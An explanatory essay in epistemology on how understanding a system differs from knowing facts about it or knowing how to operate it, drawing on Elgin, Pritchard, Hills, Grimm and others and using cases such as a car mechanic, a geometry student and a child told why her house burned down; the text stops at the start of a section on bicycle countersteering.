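# What it means to understand a system, as distinct from knowing facts about it or knowing how to operate it

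## Knowing facts, knowing how, and understanding

Understanding a system, such as an engine, a power plant or a branch of mathematics, differs from knowing facts about it and from knowing how to operate it. The three often occur together, which may be why people seldom distinguish them in everyday speech. But a person can know many facts about a system, or run it well every day, and still be at a loss when it behaves in an unfamiliar way. What such a person lacks, and whether it is anything more than further knowledge, became a central question for epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) at the end of the twentieth century.

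### One car and three people

A car's owner, driver and mechanic can each know it in a different way. The owner has read the data sheet and can say that the engine displaces 1,498 cubic centimetres, the battery supplies 12 volts and the tyres need 2.3 bar. This is propositional knowledge, knowing that something is so. The driver has never read the data sheet or looked under the bonnet, but he changes gear smoothly and holds the car on an icy bend, and he would struggle to put much of this into words. He has know-how, which is knowing how to do something. The mechanic drives badly and has to look up the tyre pressure. But when the battery light comes on, she can say that the alternator, a generator that the engine turns by a belt, has probably stopped charging the battery, and that the car will run for a while on the remaining charge. She adds that if the belt has snapped and it also turns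 the water pump, as it does on many engines, the driver should stop at once before the engine overheats.

The mechanic is answering what-if questions, which ask how a system would behave if some part or condition were different. The owner could learn what the battery light means, but that fact wouldn't tell her what is happening if the light comes on only when the headlamps are lit. The mechanic may never have read about this case either, but she reasons that headlamps draw more current, which makes the alternator harder to turn, so a worn belt may be slipping. People disagree about whether a long enough list of the right facts, especially facts about causes, would amount to the mechanic's understanding. The usual test case is a child who hears why a house burned down.

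Suppose the car will not start because the driver left the cabin light on overnight and drained the battery. He understands why it will not start. This is understanding why, which means understanding the reason or cause of a particular fact or event. The mechanic understands a whole topic, the car's electrical system, and philosophers call this objectual understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes the two by grammar: "I understand why X" expresses the first, and "I understand X", where X is a subject matter or a body of information, expresses the second. Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, similarly separates understanding that a single sentence can express from understanding of a topic. The two kinds are still related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that even to understand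 why a coffee cup spilled, a person connects the spill with something else, such as a knee that jostled the table. But the mechanic grasps many more connections than the driver does, and how they fit together, which lets her deal with faults she has not seen before.

### What a person grasps

Having the right explanation does not seem to be enough for either kind. Suppose the mechanic tells the owner over the telephone that the diodes in the alternator have failed, and the owner repeats this correctly to a friend. She has the explanation, but she has not grasped it. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, calls "grasp" a placeholder for whatever relation between a mind and the explanatory facts produces understanding, and a theory still has to specify that relation. He proposes that grasp is an ability to recognise. Roughly, a person grasps a property to the extent that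 she can recognise instances of it. The owner could not tell a failed diode from a sound one, so on this proposal her grasp is slight. Elgin takes grasp to be a broader ability to reason and act with what one has learned.

Understanding a system is usually said to mean grasping connections, in particular dependence relations. A dependence relation holds where one thing varies because another does. The charge in the battery depends on the alternator, and the alternator depends on the belt. Causation is the main example, but not all dependence is causal, since the area of a triangle depends on its height and the height does not cause anything. Anyone who grasps a dependence relation can answer some what-if questions, because the relation is about what would happen to one thing if the other changed. Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that explanation shows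 a thing's actual connections, while understanding places the thing in "a network of possibility".

Jaegwon Kim asked where these connections lie. Suppose a metal bar begins to rust. We can derive a sentence about the rust from a general law and sentences about the moisture in the air and the bar's composition. According to the view Kim called explanatory internalism, a person who understands the rusting grasps the logical link between these sentences, which is a relation among her own beliefs. Externalists hold that she grasps a relation in the world, between moisture and metal. The difference matters because beliefs can fit together well without matching anything in the world. John Greco added a distinction that reduces the disagreement somewhat, between the object of understanding and its vehicle. A driver who reads a fuel gauge and forms a belief about the petrol is using the gauge as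 a vehicle. If he became interested in the gauge itself, he would be thinking about a representation and no longer about the petrol. A scientific theory can likewise be either a vehicle of understanding or its object.

This concern with connections is old. Translators have commonly rendered Plato's and Aristotle's word *episteme* as "knowledge". Since the late 1970s some scholars have argued for "understanding" instead, because Plato's possessor of *episteme* has a systematic view of things and Aristotle's grasps their causes (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their case). Both men set the standard far higher than anyone would now, since a person can understand why a cup spilled without knowing first principles. Later epistemologists turned to single propositions, perhaps in response to scepticism, and in the philosophy of science of the 1960s Carl Hempel played understanding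 down. He took it to be largely a feeling, and noted that a bad explanation can remove a person's puzzlement as well as a good one. Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological component, belief, and that few people call knowledge merely subjective for that reason. Henk de Regt later distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Among epistemologists, three arguments revived interest in understanding. Elgin argued in the 1990s that much of science and art aims at understanding rather than knowledge. Linda Zagzebski objected that a theory of intellectual virtue is one-sided if it considers only knowledge. Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding is worth more than any of its parts, such as truth or justification, while knowledge is not.

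### Elgin's account and a student of geometry

Elgin sets out her position at length in *True Enough* (2017) and condenses it into one sentence in *Models in Scientific Understanding*. She holds that understanding a topic means endorsing, on reflection, a connected network of commitments about it. The network must be in reflective equilibrium, rest on fact, respond to evidence, and enable nontrivial inference, argument and perhaps action.

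Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy has learned school geometry by heart. He can recite that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, that its area is half the base times the height, and that in a right-angled triangle the square on the longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two sides. He can also write out the textbook proof of the angle sum, which starts with a line through the top corner parallel to the base. The angles between this line and the triangle's two sides equal the two angles at the base, and together with the top angle they form a straight line, so the three angles add up to 180 degrees. By ordinary standards he knows these facts, because they are true, he believes them, and he learned them from a reliable book. He can also use the area formula, and correctly answers 12 for a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 4.

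Then the teacher changes the questions.

- What do the angles of a pentagon add up to? His book has no line on pentagons, and it does not occur to him to cut the figure from one corner into three triangles, which gives 540 degrees.
- How long a pole will fit into a lift shaft with a floor of 3 metres by 4 and a height of 12? He needs the theorem about right-angled triangles twice (3 and 4 give 5, then 5 and 12 give 13). Nobody has drawn the triangles for him, and he does not see them.
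- If the top corner of a triangle slides along a line parallel to the base, what happens to the area? It stays the same, since neither base nor height changes. Without numbers he has nothing to put into his formula.
- On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles. That makes 270 degrees. How can this be?

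He can answer the last question only by saying that the drawing must be wrong. A classmate who understands the proof, though she may know no more theorems than he does, goes back to the step that introduces a parallel. She sees that this step fails on a globe, where great circles take the place of straight lines and always meet. She concludes that the theorem holds for flat surfaces.

More items of the same sort would not help the boy much. Elgin (1999), in *Education and the Advancement of Understanding*, made this complaint about E. D. Hirsch's list of facts that every fourth-grader should know, which she found "slightly silly". In her view, a good education at that age depends on the level of understanding a child has reached and the resources she can use to take it further. Reformers of mathematics teaching still make this point. In a report on geometry for ages 3 to 19, the Joint Mathematical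 Council, a British body, recommended that schools move beyond memorised procedures and formulas and have students explore patterns and form their own conjectures (JMC (2026)).

In Elgin's terms, the boy has many of the sentences of geometry but little of its framework. Elgin calls a framework an "account". According to Malfatti (2020), in *Introduction to the topical collection "True enough?"*, an account includes not only claims about the topic but also the methods, rules and definitions that a person recognises as valid, and the values and goals that guide her inquiries. In geometry these would include the conviction that a careful measurement is not a proof, the habit of adding a line to a figure to see what it reveals, and the rule that a theorem can be relied on only where the assumptions of its proof hold. The classmate used the habit on the pentagon and the rule on the globe, and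 neither is a fact about triangles.

The commitments in a framework have to fit together, and Elgin uses reflective equilibrium, an idea she takes from Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, to explain how a person achieves this. She starts from commitments that already have some claim on her, however weak, then revises, adds and discards until they all fit. Any commitment can be revised, and general principles may give way to particular judgements as well as the reverse. Elgin (2020), in *Replies*, a response to fourteen papers on her work, gives a moral example. Someone believes that it is wrong to inflict pain on people for no reason, and also that pain hurts. She concludes that inflicting it is wrong because pain hurts. Then she notices that this reasoning doesn't depend on the words "on people", and that many animals feel pain. She drops the words, which extends her moral theory to animals,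 though she had not set out to discuss them. A person can even adopt a commitment that has no independent evidence. Elgin says that physicists had grounds for introducing the positron before anyone had such evidence for it, because they were committed to the electron and to symmetry.

Lisa Warenski questioned whether any coherent story would qualify on this view. Her example was the Central Park Five, teenagers whom New York courts convicted of an attack on a jogger that they had not committed. She argued that the newspapers' story was coherent, at least to white New Yorkers. Elgin replies that believing an account to be coherent does not make it so. The confessions came under duress and contradicted one another, and the accused could not have got from one crime scene to the other in the time available. Elgin also does not use coherence as her standard. She requires an account to be at least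 as reasonable as any available alternative, and white New Yorkers had such an alternative.

That answers the example but perhaps not the worry, because a community may have no better alternative. Elgin concedes this about the oracle at Delphi. Even if it predicted better than every rival oracle, one would not want to say that it gave anyone an understanding of the future. She therefore needs the other clauses of her definition, on fact and evidence. She speaks of a tether between an account and the phenomena, and in *True Enough* she denies only that truth is the sole acceptable tether. The most contested part of her theory is how tight the tether must be.

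Elgin thinks a person's attitude toward the network is better described as acceptance than as belief. She takes the notion of acceptance from L. Jonathan Cohen. To accept a claim is to be willing and able to use it in inference or action when trying to find something out or get something right. Belief, or "conviction" as she calls it in *True Enough*, is a disposition to feel that the claim is true. A geometry teacher can treat a chalk stroke as a line without width, and reason from that, without feeling that it is true of the chalk. Scientists do the same on a larger scale with what Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, claims whose departure from truth does not matter for the purpose at hand. Acceptance is also under a person's control in a way that feeling convinced is not.

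Under this definition, the boy is convinced of all of school geometry but accepts rather little of it, which is a slightly odd result. For example, he is willing to use the angle sum in new inferences but isn't able to.

In Elgin's fullest account, which Colombo quotes in his review of *True Enough*, understanding a topic is knowing how to draw some inferences and refrain from others, how to perform some actions and refrain from others, and how to evaluate and criticise such inferences and actions. The inferences must not be trivial. Collin Rice had proposed that the more a person grasps about how a thing could have been otherwise, the better she understands it. Elgin answers that "If pigs had wings, they could fly" is correct but teaches nothing about pigs or flight. She finds a better measure of understanding in a case she takes from Emma Gordon and Jennifer Lackey, in which a physician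 hears from an intern that a patient's tests show pancreatic cancer. If the intern is right and reliable, the physician may well know that the patient has it. Yet she seems to be in no position to break the news until she has studied the results herself, because the patient will ask detailed questions about his condition and what would happen under different courses of action, and he is entitled to answers.

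Elgin thinks a person can understand something without being able to put it into words. She disagrees here with Christoph Baumberger and Georg Brun, who had proposed that a person who understands a theory can use it to explain things. She borrows from Peter Lipton the example of a student using an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. The student cannot say why some planets seem at times to move backwards across the sky, but she can turn the model to show it. To check that this isn't luck, one can ask her to show what would happen if Mercury were a little further from the sun. If her displays keep coming out right, Elgin sees no reason to deny that she understands. The geometry student, by contrast, has the words but cannot answer such what-if questions. Elgin also thinks an understanding could be purely mathematical, provided that the person can tell what would happen if things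 were different. She does not share the suspicion, which Baumberger and Brun take from de Regt, that calculation lets people reach a solution without understanding. The trouble with the boy's answer of 12 is therefore that he could not have said what would happen to it if the triangle leaned over, not that he got it from a formula.

All this makes understanding an accomplishment. A person can gain propositional knowledge with little effort, for example by opening his eyes and seeing that it is raining. Nobody comes to understand geometry that way, and a teacher cannot simply pass that understanding on, because the student has to fit the pieces together and become able to use them. Elgin also applies a standard of correctness. In a passage of *True Enough* discussed in *Elgin on understanding* (Gordon 2019), she calls know-how "a capacity to do something well, or rightly, or correctly". She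 therefore considers it more than a bundle of dispositions, which is what she takes Gilbert Ryle to have reduced it to. Her example is Meg, a driver from a small town in Kansas who visits New York City. Most of the United States permits a right turn at a red light, but New York City forbids it. Meg doesn't know this, and she waits at every red light because the traffic frightens her. Although she complies with New York's traffic law, she does not know how to obey it, because the law plays no part in what she does. Much the same is true of the boy, who gets the area right although the reason for the formula plays no part in his doing so.

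Gordon is not fully persuaded. A skater who lands a difficult jump achieves something, but it is less clear that she achieves anything while she lies in bed and knows how to do it. The doubt seems less pressing for understanding. The classmate's commitments fit together even while she sleeps, because she once worked to make them fit.

Frameworks change, and this is central to Elgin's latest book, *Epistemic Ecology* (2025). She criticises mainstream epistemology for studying static states. She treats people as agents rather than onlookers, who build practices and procedures to get round their limitations and correct their mistakes. According to the publisher's description on Barnes & Noble, she holds that whether a commitment is acceptable depends largely on the resources it provides for making further progress. Her 1999 paper already describes learners as starting from what they think they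 know and building from there. The newer book gives more weight to other people. According to the New Books Network's introduction to an interview with her, individuals correct themselves by standards that their community endorses, and they contribute to those standards in turn.

The triangle on the globe shows why revision is part of understanding. The boy holds the angle sum as an isolated fact, so he can only keep it or discard it. The classmate can repair it because she knows which step failed and what else depends on that step. She can also check whether her result about the pentagon holds on a globe (it does not). In her *Replies*, Elgin notes that such connections also make mistakes harder to correct, because one cannot remove a mistake from a network and leave everything else in place. It takes judgement to decide which neighbouring commitments to give up.

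### The creationist who teaches evolution

Elgin requires, with good reason, that a person endorse the framework through which she understands. Gordon, who calls this requirement the Endorsement Thesis, illustrates it with a man who is terrified of water and a friend who doesn't know why. The friend invents a coherent story in which the man's parents once punished him harshly near water, and he can draw all the right inferences from it. Even if the story happens to be true, the friend does not understand the fear as long as he regards the story as make-believe. He may come to understand the fear once he has evidence for the story and commits himself to it.

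Gordon then gives a case, adapted from Lackey, that points the other way. Stella is a university professor and a devout Christian who has believed in creation since childhood and thinks the theory of evolution is false. She also reads the current journals and teaches advanced graduate seminars on evolution, and students and colleagues admire her for her appreciation of how the theory holds together. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and says that her creationism rests on faith. It is hard to deny that Stella understands evolution, and if she does, understanding a theory does not require endorsing it.

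Gordon considers but rejects the defence that Stella accepts evolution, in Elgin's sense, without believing it. Elgin introduced acceptance so that people could understand by means of claims they do not believe. Accepting a claim, by her definition, includes being willing to pass it on to others by testimony, and Stella does something very like that for a living. But she acts as if evolution were true only in the seminar room, and presumably nowhere else. If someone believes that his mother loves him only while he is talking to his therapist, we would not say that he is disposed to believe it, and Gordon thinks Stella's case is parallel.

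A practical test supports Elgin. If someone asked Stella where to look for a fossil halfway between fishes and four-legged animals, she would name rock of the right age as promptly as any colleague. But if both were offered money for a season's digging, with no students present, the colleague would go, while Stella, if she is consistent, would see no reason to expect anything there. She therefore fails the "willing" part of Elgin's formula, "willing and able", whereas the geometry student failed the "able" part.

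Elgin herself takes this view. She replies that Stella neither believes nor accepts the theory, and understands only the theory itself, not how the diversity of life on earth came about. A literary scholar understands *Paradise Lost* in much the same way, as does a historian of science who understands the theory of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. In Greco's terms, Stella has made the theory the object of her understanding instead of its vehicle. Gordon had foreseen this answer and thought it too quick, because the theory Stella has mastered is well founded, and that ought to put her in a better position than someone who has mastered astrology, which has no basis in reality.

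Acceptance alone does not explain why Stella lacks understanding. Physicists model the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for some purposes and as a rigid shell for others. They believe neither model and use each only within limits, yet Elgin says that they accept both and understand the nucleus through them. Stella also uses a theory she does not believe, within limits, so the difference has to lie in what sets those limits. Physicists stop using the liquid drop model where its inaccuracy about the nucleus begins to matter, whereas Stella stops using evolution when she leaves the seminar room. She grants that the evidence favours evolution as an account of life, but declines to use it as one. She therefore fails the clause in Elgin's definition that requires a network to respond to evidence. Elgin needs both that clause and acceptance to conclude that the physicists understand and Stella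 does not.

The verdict seems right, though it implies that two people with the same evidence and the same skill can differ in what they understand because one of them withholds her commitment to the theory. That implication is uncomfortable but acceptable, because when somebody asks Stella in earnest why there are so many kinds of beetle, she wrongly answers that God made them so. An examiner who marked only her answers about what the theory predicts would find nothing wrong, and would have to ask about the beetles to learn that she and her colleague differ.

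## The child who is told why the house burned down

A man comes home and finds his house on fire. The officer in charge tells him that faulty wiring caused it. When his small daughter asks why the house burned down, he gives her the same answer. She has good reason to trust him, and his answer is correct. But she knows only that wires make the lamps come on, and has no idea how they could start a fire.

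Pritchard (2009), in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, uses a case of this sort to distinguish understanding why from knowing why. On the usual account, a person knows why something happened if she knows that it happened because of some particular thing. The child knows that the house burned down because of the wiring, so she knows why it burned down. Yet most philosophers who discuss the case deny that she understands why. Her father does understand, although he is not an electrician, because he has a rough idea of how the wiring caused the fire. A damaged wire gets hot and can ignite the wood beside it. Pritchard concludes that understanding why requires some idea of how the cause produced the effect.

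Pritchard later made a similar point about the tides, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows why they occur. But she would normally go on asking questions, such as why there are usually two high tides a day when the moon passes overhead only once. Pritchard takes this as a sign that inquiry aims at understanding, since it does not end with knowledge of the cause.

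Both examples show that one piece of causal knowledge is not enough for understanding. But the child may only need more knowledge. She does not know, for example, that current heats a wire, that a loose connection concentrates the heat in one spot, or that dry timber catches easily. Reductionists, who hold that understanding is a kind of knowledge, say she lacks only facts like these, while their opponents say she lacks an ability.

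### Six abilities

Alison Hills, whose own interest is in ethics, has given the most detailed account of what the ability would be. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person believes on someone's word that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a vague sense of how that reason supports the conclusion. According to Hills, this person needs "cognitive control" over the relationship between the two, which means being able to use it to draw inferences. In a 2016 paper, Hills divides this control into six abilities, which a person who understands why something is so can exercise in suitable circumstances. The questions and answers below apply them to the fire.

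| Ability | A question for the child | Her likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| To follow someone else's explanation of the fact | The fire officer says that a loose wire got hot and the wooden wall next to it caught light. What set the wall on fire? | "The hot wire." |
| To explain the fact in her own words | Why did the house burn down? Try to say it without the words "faulty wiring". | "The wires were bad." |
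| To infer the fact from the reason for it | Suppose all you knew about a house was that it had faulty wiring. What might happen there? | "The lamps won't come on." |
| To infer a similar fact from a similar reason | The cord of your grandmother's iron has worn through to the metal. What might happen? | "It won't get hot." |
| To give the reason, starting from the fact | Why did your house burn down? | "Because of faulty wiring." |
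| To give a similar reason for a similar fact | A shed with an old electric heater in it has burned down. What might have caused that? | "I don't know. Nobody told me." |

The child can give the reason for her own fire because she remembers it, but she can't give one for the shed. Her answers about the faulty house and the iron are sensible, since broken things do stop working, but fire does not occur to her. She does best at following the officer's explanation, which complicates Pritchard's case. The officer's sentence contains what her father left out. If she takes it in, she has started to understand, and a minute later she might give a better answer about the iron. Her lack of understanding is easy to fix, which is some evidence for the reductionists.

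Hills's requirements resemble Elgin's requirement that a person be able to draw nontrivial inferences, but they concern a single fact instead of a whole topic. Hills also allows that people can have these abilities to different degrees. Whether the abilities amount to know-how is a separate dispute.

Stephen Grimm argues that understanding involves abilities because what we understand is a structure whose parts depend on one another. We can picture this structure as a map, with points for variables and arrows showing which variables affect which. In the fire, the current and the state of the connection both affect the temperature of the wire, and the temperature and the nearby material both affect whether anything catches light. Each variable can take different values, so a person has not grasped the map unless she can work out what would follow from changing one of them. The father can work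 out that if he had switched off the electricity at the mains before going out, no current would have flowed, the wire would have stayed cold, and the house would still be standing, however loose the connection was. His daughter's map has only the wiring and the fire, with one arrow between them.

### Replies from the reductionists

Emily Sullivan doubts that abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge, because ordinary knowledge requires them too. A driver knows that the traffic light is red only if she would have noticed if it had been green. Kareem Khalifa agrees, and calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial" (both positions appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But the comparison is not quite fair, because the driver uses eyesight she already has to form a belief that need not enable her to do anything new. Someone who comes to understand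 the fire gains new abilities, such as seeing the danger in a worn cord. Sullivan is right that the mere presence of an ability proves little, but it matters whether the ability comes before the knowledge or results from the understanding.

A second reply concerns what the child knows. If she treats "because of faulty wiring" only as words that satisfy adults, she hardly knows that the wiring caused the fire, only that the sentence is true. She then neither knows nor understands why the house burned down. If she really takes the wiring to be the cause, she can work out that with sound wiring the house would not have burned down, or not on that day, and that an electrician might save the next house. She then seems to have a little knowledge and a little understanding of why it burned down. Paulina Sliwa holds that understanding why is the same as knowing why, and she accepts the consequence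 that the child understands a little.

That consequence is less strange than it sounds. If a neighbour asks whether the children understand why they are living with their aunt, the father may well say yes. But father and daughter both know that the wiring caused the fire, and he understands much better than she does why it happened. Simply equating understanding with knowledge leaves out this difference, because understanding comes in degrees and knowledge of a single proposition isn't usually thought to.

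Christoph Kelp therefore defines degrees of understanding by their distance from an ideal. Maximal understanding of something, in his view, is fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge of it, and a person understands more the closer she comes to that. Knowledge is well connected when a person holds some parts of it on the basis of others. An investigator who has examined the ruin knows where the fire began and which electrical connection failed. She found melted copper there and knows what temperature melts copper, so she concludes that the connection overheated. The father knows a few of these facts and how they connect, while his daughter knows one fact in isolation. Kelp adds that when we say without qualification that someone understands, we mean that she comes close enough to the ideal for the purpose at hand, so the father may count as understanding the fire at the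 dinner table but not as a witness in court.

Khalifa ranks understanding on two scales. One person understands better than another if she grasps more of the factors that explain the event and of the relations between them, or if her grasp is more like scientific knowledge. By scientific knowledge he means, roughly, what a person learns by comparing an explanation with its plausible rivals and testing them against evidence. The investigator has considered arson, lightning and a dropped cigarette, and can say what she would have found in each case. The father has considered none of them and relies on the officer, just as his daughter relies on him, so father and daughter are much closer together on this second scale than on the first. Khalifa puts anyone who believes an explanation that is at least approximately true at the bottom of both scales. The child believes such an explanation, so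 she has minimal understanding.

Suppose the father teaches his daughter ten more sentences about current, heat and timber, and she learns them by heart, as the geometry student learned his theorems. She might still say that the iron won't get hot. Kelp can answer for the reductionists that her new knowledge is badly connected, since she doesn't hold any of the ten beliefs on the basis of the others. This is a good answer, but it gives up the idea that she needs only further facts, because basing one belief on another doesn't add an eleventh belief. Kelp's theory still contains only knowledge, but the way that knowledge is connected accounts for much of what Hills attributes to abilities, and they would probably agree about which children understand.

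### Litmus paper and watering eyes

The child in Pritchard's case knows almost nothing relevant, but Bradford Skow's litmus paper example raises the same problem for ordinary adults. Someone dips blue litmus paper in acid and it turns red. Many people know that it turned red because of the acid but have no idea what acid does to the dye. They seem to know why the paper changed colour without understanding why.

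Grimm replies with the case of a cook whose eyes water while she chops an onion. She knows that the onion is responsible, but she has never heard that a cut onion gives off an irritating gas. It would be odd to tell her that she doesn't understand why her eyes are watering. If she does understand, not knowing the mechanism can't be what stops people from understanding the litmus paper.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. "Why did this strip turn red?" and "Why does acid turn litmus red?" are different questions that are easy to confuse. A person who has used litmus at school can answer several what-if questions about the strip. Lemon juice would also have turned it red, and plain water would have left it blue. The cook likewise expects her tears to stop if she puts down the knife, and she doesn't expect a carrot to cause any. Both understand one dependence but not another that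 underlies it. So Skow's example shows that there is more to know, but it gives no reason to think that what they lack is something other than knowledge.

Cases as easy as the cook's also cast doubt on the idea that understanding is always an accomplishment. J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon mention a tumble-dryer that won't run because nobody has plugged it in. A person who notices the plug on the floor understands at once why the machine isn't running, without overcoming any real obstacle. Carter and Gordon conclude that only understanding a wide subject has the special value that Pritchard and others claim for understanding in general. Elgin's account is largely unaffected because it concerns topics.

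### Levels of explanation

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, presents a formal logic for saying both that a person understands why something is so and that she understands it better than someone else does. The opening example is the question of why the Earth orbits the Sun, where the standard for understanding rises with the setting. In a primary school, a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit counts as understanding. She would not in a university seminar, and a student who passes there might fail before a panel of astrophysicists.

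An earlier logic, on which Wei builds, represents knowing why in the form ∃t K(t : p). In words, there is some explanation t such that the person knows that t explains p. Understanding why takes a second explanation, ∃t₁∃t₂ K(t₂ : (t₁ : p)), where t₂ explains why t₁ explains p. Let p be the fact that the house burned down, t₁ the faulty wiring, and t₂ the heating of the loose connection. The child has only t₁ and her father has both. The new system replaces this single step with a ladder of levels. Level 1 is minimal understanding, which Wei equates with knowing why, and level 2 is everyday understanding. Some higher level stands for the understanding of a typical scientist, and ideal understanding means reaching every finite level. (The ranking comes from Khalifa.)

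On this ladder, the child is at level 1 and her father is at level 2. Sliwa and Pritchard then agree about what she has and differ over whether "understands" applies from level 1 or level 2, a much smaller disagreement than they seemed to have. But Wei is firm that someone who knows the house burned down and has no idea of the cause lacks even a minimal understanding of why it did.

Wei's rules grade a combination of two usable explanations lower than either one alone, because the combination doesn't specify which cause was at work. Suppose lightning, arson, a campfire or a faulty power line might have caused a forest fire, and an investigator has an explanation ready for each. She can join them into one explanation, "it was one of these four". This is available whenever any one of its parts is, so in a sense it covers more, but it no longer identifies the cause. By this measure, the child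 who has heard only about the wiring may have a better explanation than an adult who can name four possible causes but can't choose between them.

The ladder does not settle the argument about abilities. It leaves open what makes one standard higher than another, which might be greater detail, better integration with the rest of science, or an explanation that holds up under more varied conditions. It also records only the explanations people have, not what they can do with them. If the child memorized the sentence about the loose connection and knew it was true because her father told her, the two-step formula would apparently move her up the ladder, whatever she then said about the iron.

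### Telling someone why

The child may lack understanding because she got her answer from her father. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer the way knowledge does. A passenger can come to know that the next train arrives at 4:15 by hearing it from a guard, but a teacher can explain type 2 diabetes perfectly well to a class and leave half of them without any understanding of it. Linda Zagzebski's explanation is that each person has to grasp the subject first hand. Hills's explanation is that understanding is an ability, and people can't pass on abilities by describing them.

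Grimm offers a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports along with the rest of this debate. You arrive late for a meeting, I ask why, and you say "traffic". That one word is enough for me to understand why you are late, because I already know how traffic delays people. Kenneth Boyd and others generalise the point, arguing that being told a cause gives someone understanding when they already have the right background concepts. An electrician who heard what the father told his daughter could immediately answer every question in the table. The child lacks those concepts, so she gets very little from the same words. Xingming Hu argues that even she gains a little understanding, because knowing a cause always brings some.

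Zagzebski's point about grasping first hand proves less than it seems to, since people must also form their own beliefs, yet they pass knowledge to one another all the time. Knowledge needs background too. If the officer had told the child that arcing across a carbonised path caused the fire, she would not have come to know it, because she could not have formed the belief. The difference therefore seems to be one of degree, with understanding usually needing more background than knowledge.

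Moral questions may be an exception. It seems odd to decide whether eating meat is wrong by asking a reliable person and adopting the answer, but not to find out a train time that way. A common explanation is that on moral questions we want understanding, which testimony does not easily provide. Laura Callahan adds that moral understanding includes emotional responses. If she is right, a person could know every relevant fact about the meat industry, and how the facts are connected, and still lack moral understanding because none of it moves her. Moral understanding would then be different from knowledge, but the argument doesn't extend to house fires, which a person can understand without feeling anything in particular.

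### Understanding by luck

All of these arguments except Callahan's start with a person who knows something but doesn't understand it, so a reductionist can always reply that the person doesn't know enough. Separating understanding from knowledge altogether requires an example of someone who understands without knowing. Pritchard tried to provide one in a second example about a fire.

*Reassessing Lucky Understanding* discusses a version of the case in which Nero comes home to find his house in flames and asks a firefighter what caused it. The firefighter correctly tells him it was a faulty breaker box. Nero doesn't realise that he has picked one of the few real firefighters on the scene. Many of the others are only wearing the uniform and would have given him a plausible but false answer. Philosophers call this environmental luck. Their standard example is a driver who looks at the one real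 barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. Many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn, because she could easily have been wrong. Pritchard likewise denies that Nero knows the breaker box caused the fire. But Nero does seem to understand why his house is burning, because he learned the cause from someone who knew it and can see how a faulty breaker box might start a fire. Hills agrees that a person can understand something despite this kind of luck. If both judgments about Nero are right, understanding why something happens is not a kind of knowledge.

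Suppose instead that Nero asks one of the impostors, who makes up the story about the breaker box and happens to be right. This is Gettier luck, named after Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 described people with justified beliefs that were true only by coincidence. Pritchard thinks that Nero neither knows nor understands why the house burned down in this case, because a person's grasp has to come from a reliable source and the impostor isn't one.

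Kvanvig does not require even that. He imagines a reader with dyslexia who studies a history of the Comanche, the people who dominated the southern Great Plains in the nineteenth century. The book is full of errors, but by a one-in-a-billion chance her misreadings correct every one. Her picture of the period is accurate and coherent, and it fits the evidence as she has it. Kvanvig thinks that she understands the subject because she combines her information properly into a unified body. In his view, only knowledge requires a connection to the world that is more than accidental.

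The ability view gives Kvanvig some support, since none of Hills's six abilities is defined by how a person acquired it, just as a man who learned to swim by falling off a boat can still swim. The reader could tell us what the Comanche gained from their horses and what they might have done without them. Critics still find it hard to believe that anyone could come to understand the world by sheer luck, or as the victim of a massive deception. The example also involves a coincidence so enormous that nobody has practice judging such cases, so I would not base a theory on our judgment of it. Pritchard's firefighters are a better case because people do sometimes find the one honest source among many bad ones.

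A reductionist can still reply in several ways. He can say that Nero does know, since he spoke to a real firefighter and the impostors had no part in the conversation. Or he can say that Nero does not understand either. Grimm, Greco and Khalifa all hold that understanding is at least as vulnerable to luck as knowledge is. He can also say that when we credit Nero with understanding, we may be thinking of his general knowledge of how a breaker box can start a fire. Nero has had that knowledge for a long time, and luck affects only his belief that a breaker box started this fire. Ordinary speakers' judgments don't settle the matter, since experiments have found only mixed support for the idea that people attribute understanding in lucky cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

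Finn Dellsén makes a related argument that doesn't depend on luck. A mechanic correctly explains to a man how a car engine works, but the man then receives misleading evidence that the mechanic is unreliable. He now has reason to doubt the explanation, so on most accounts he no longer knows it. Dellsén thinks the man still understands the engine, because it still works the way he takes it to work. This seems right only while the man keeps relying on the explanation. If he does, he can still find the fault in a stalled engine, but he is ignoring his evidence, which Elgin's definition does not allow. If he stops, he is in much the same position as Gordon's friend, who has the true story about the fear of water but treats it as make-believe.

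Of the arguments here, only those from luck and from misleading evidence could show that understanding a fire or an engine is not a kind of knowledge. They persuade mainly people who already think of understanding as an ability a person has now, however they acquired it. Anyone who thinks, as Elgin does, that understanding must also be responsive to evidence will find them much weaker.

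## Riding a bicycle without knowing how it works

If understanding requires an ability, as Hills and Elgin hold, it can't be just the ability to operate a system, because people operate many systems well without understanding them. The bicycle is the standard example. Most people learn to ride one, but few can say what they do to stay upright, and for about a century the usual scientific explanation was partly wrong.

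### Steering left to turn right

A cyclist who wants to turn right first steers slightly to the left. The wheels roll to the left while her body keeps going straight, so the bicycle tips to the right. She then turns the handlebars to the right and follows the curve. If she steered right from the start, the wheels would move out from under her and she would fall to the left. Riders do this thousands of times without noticing.

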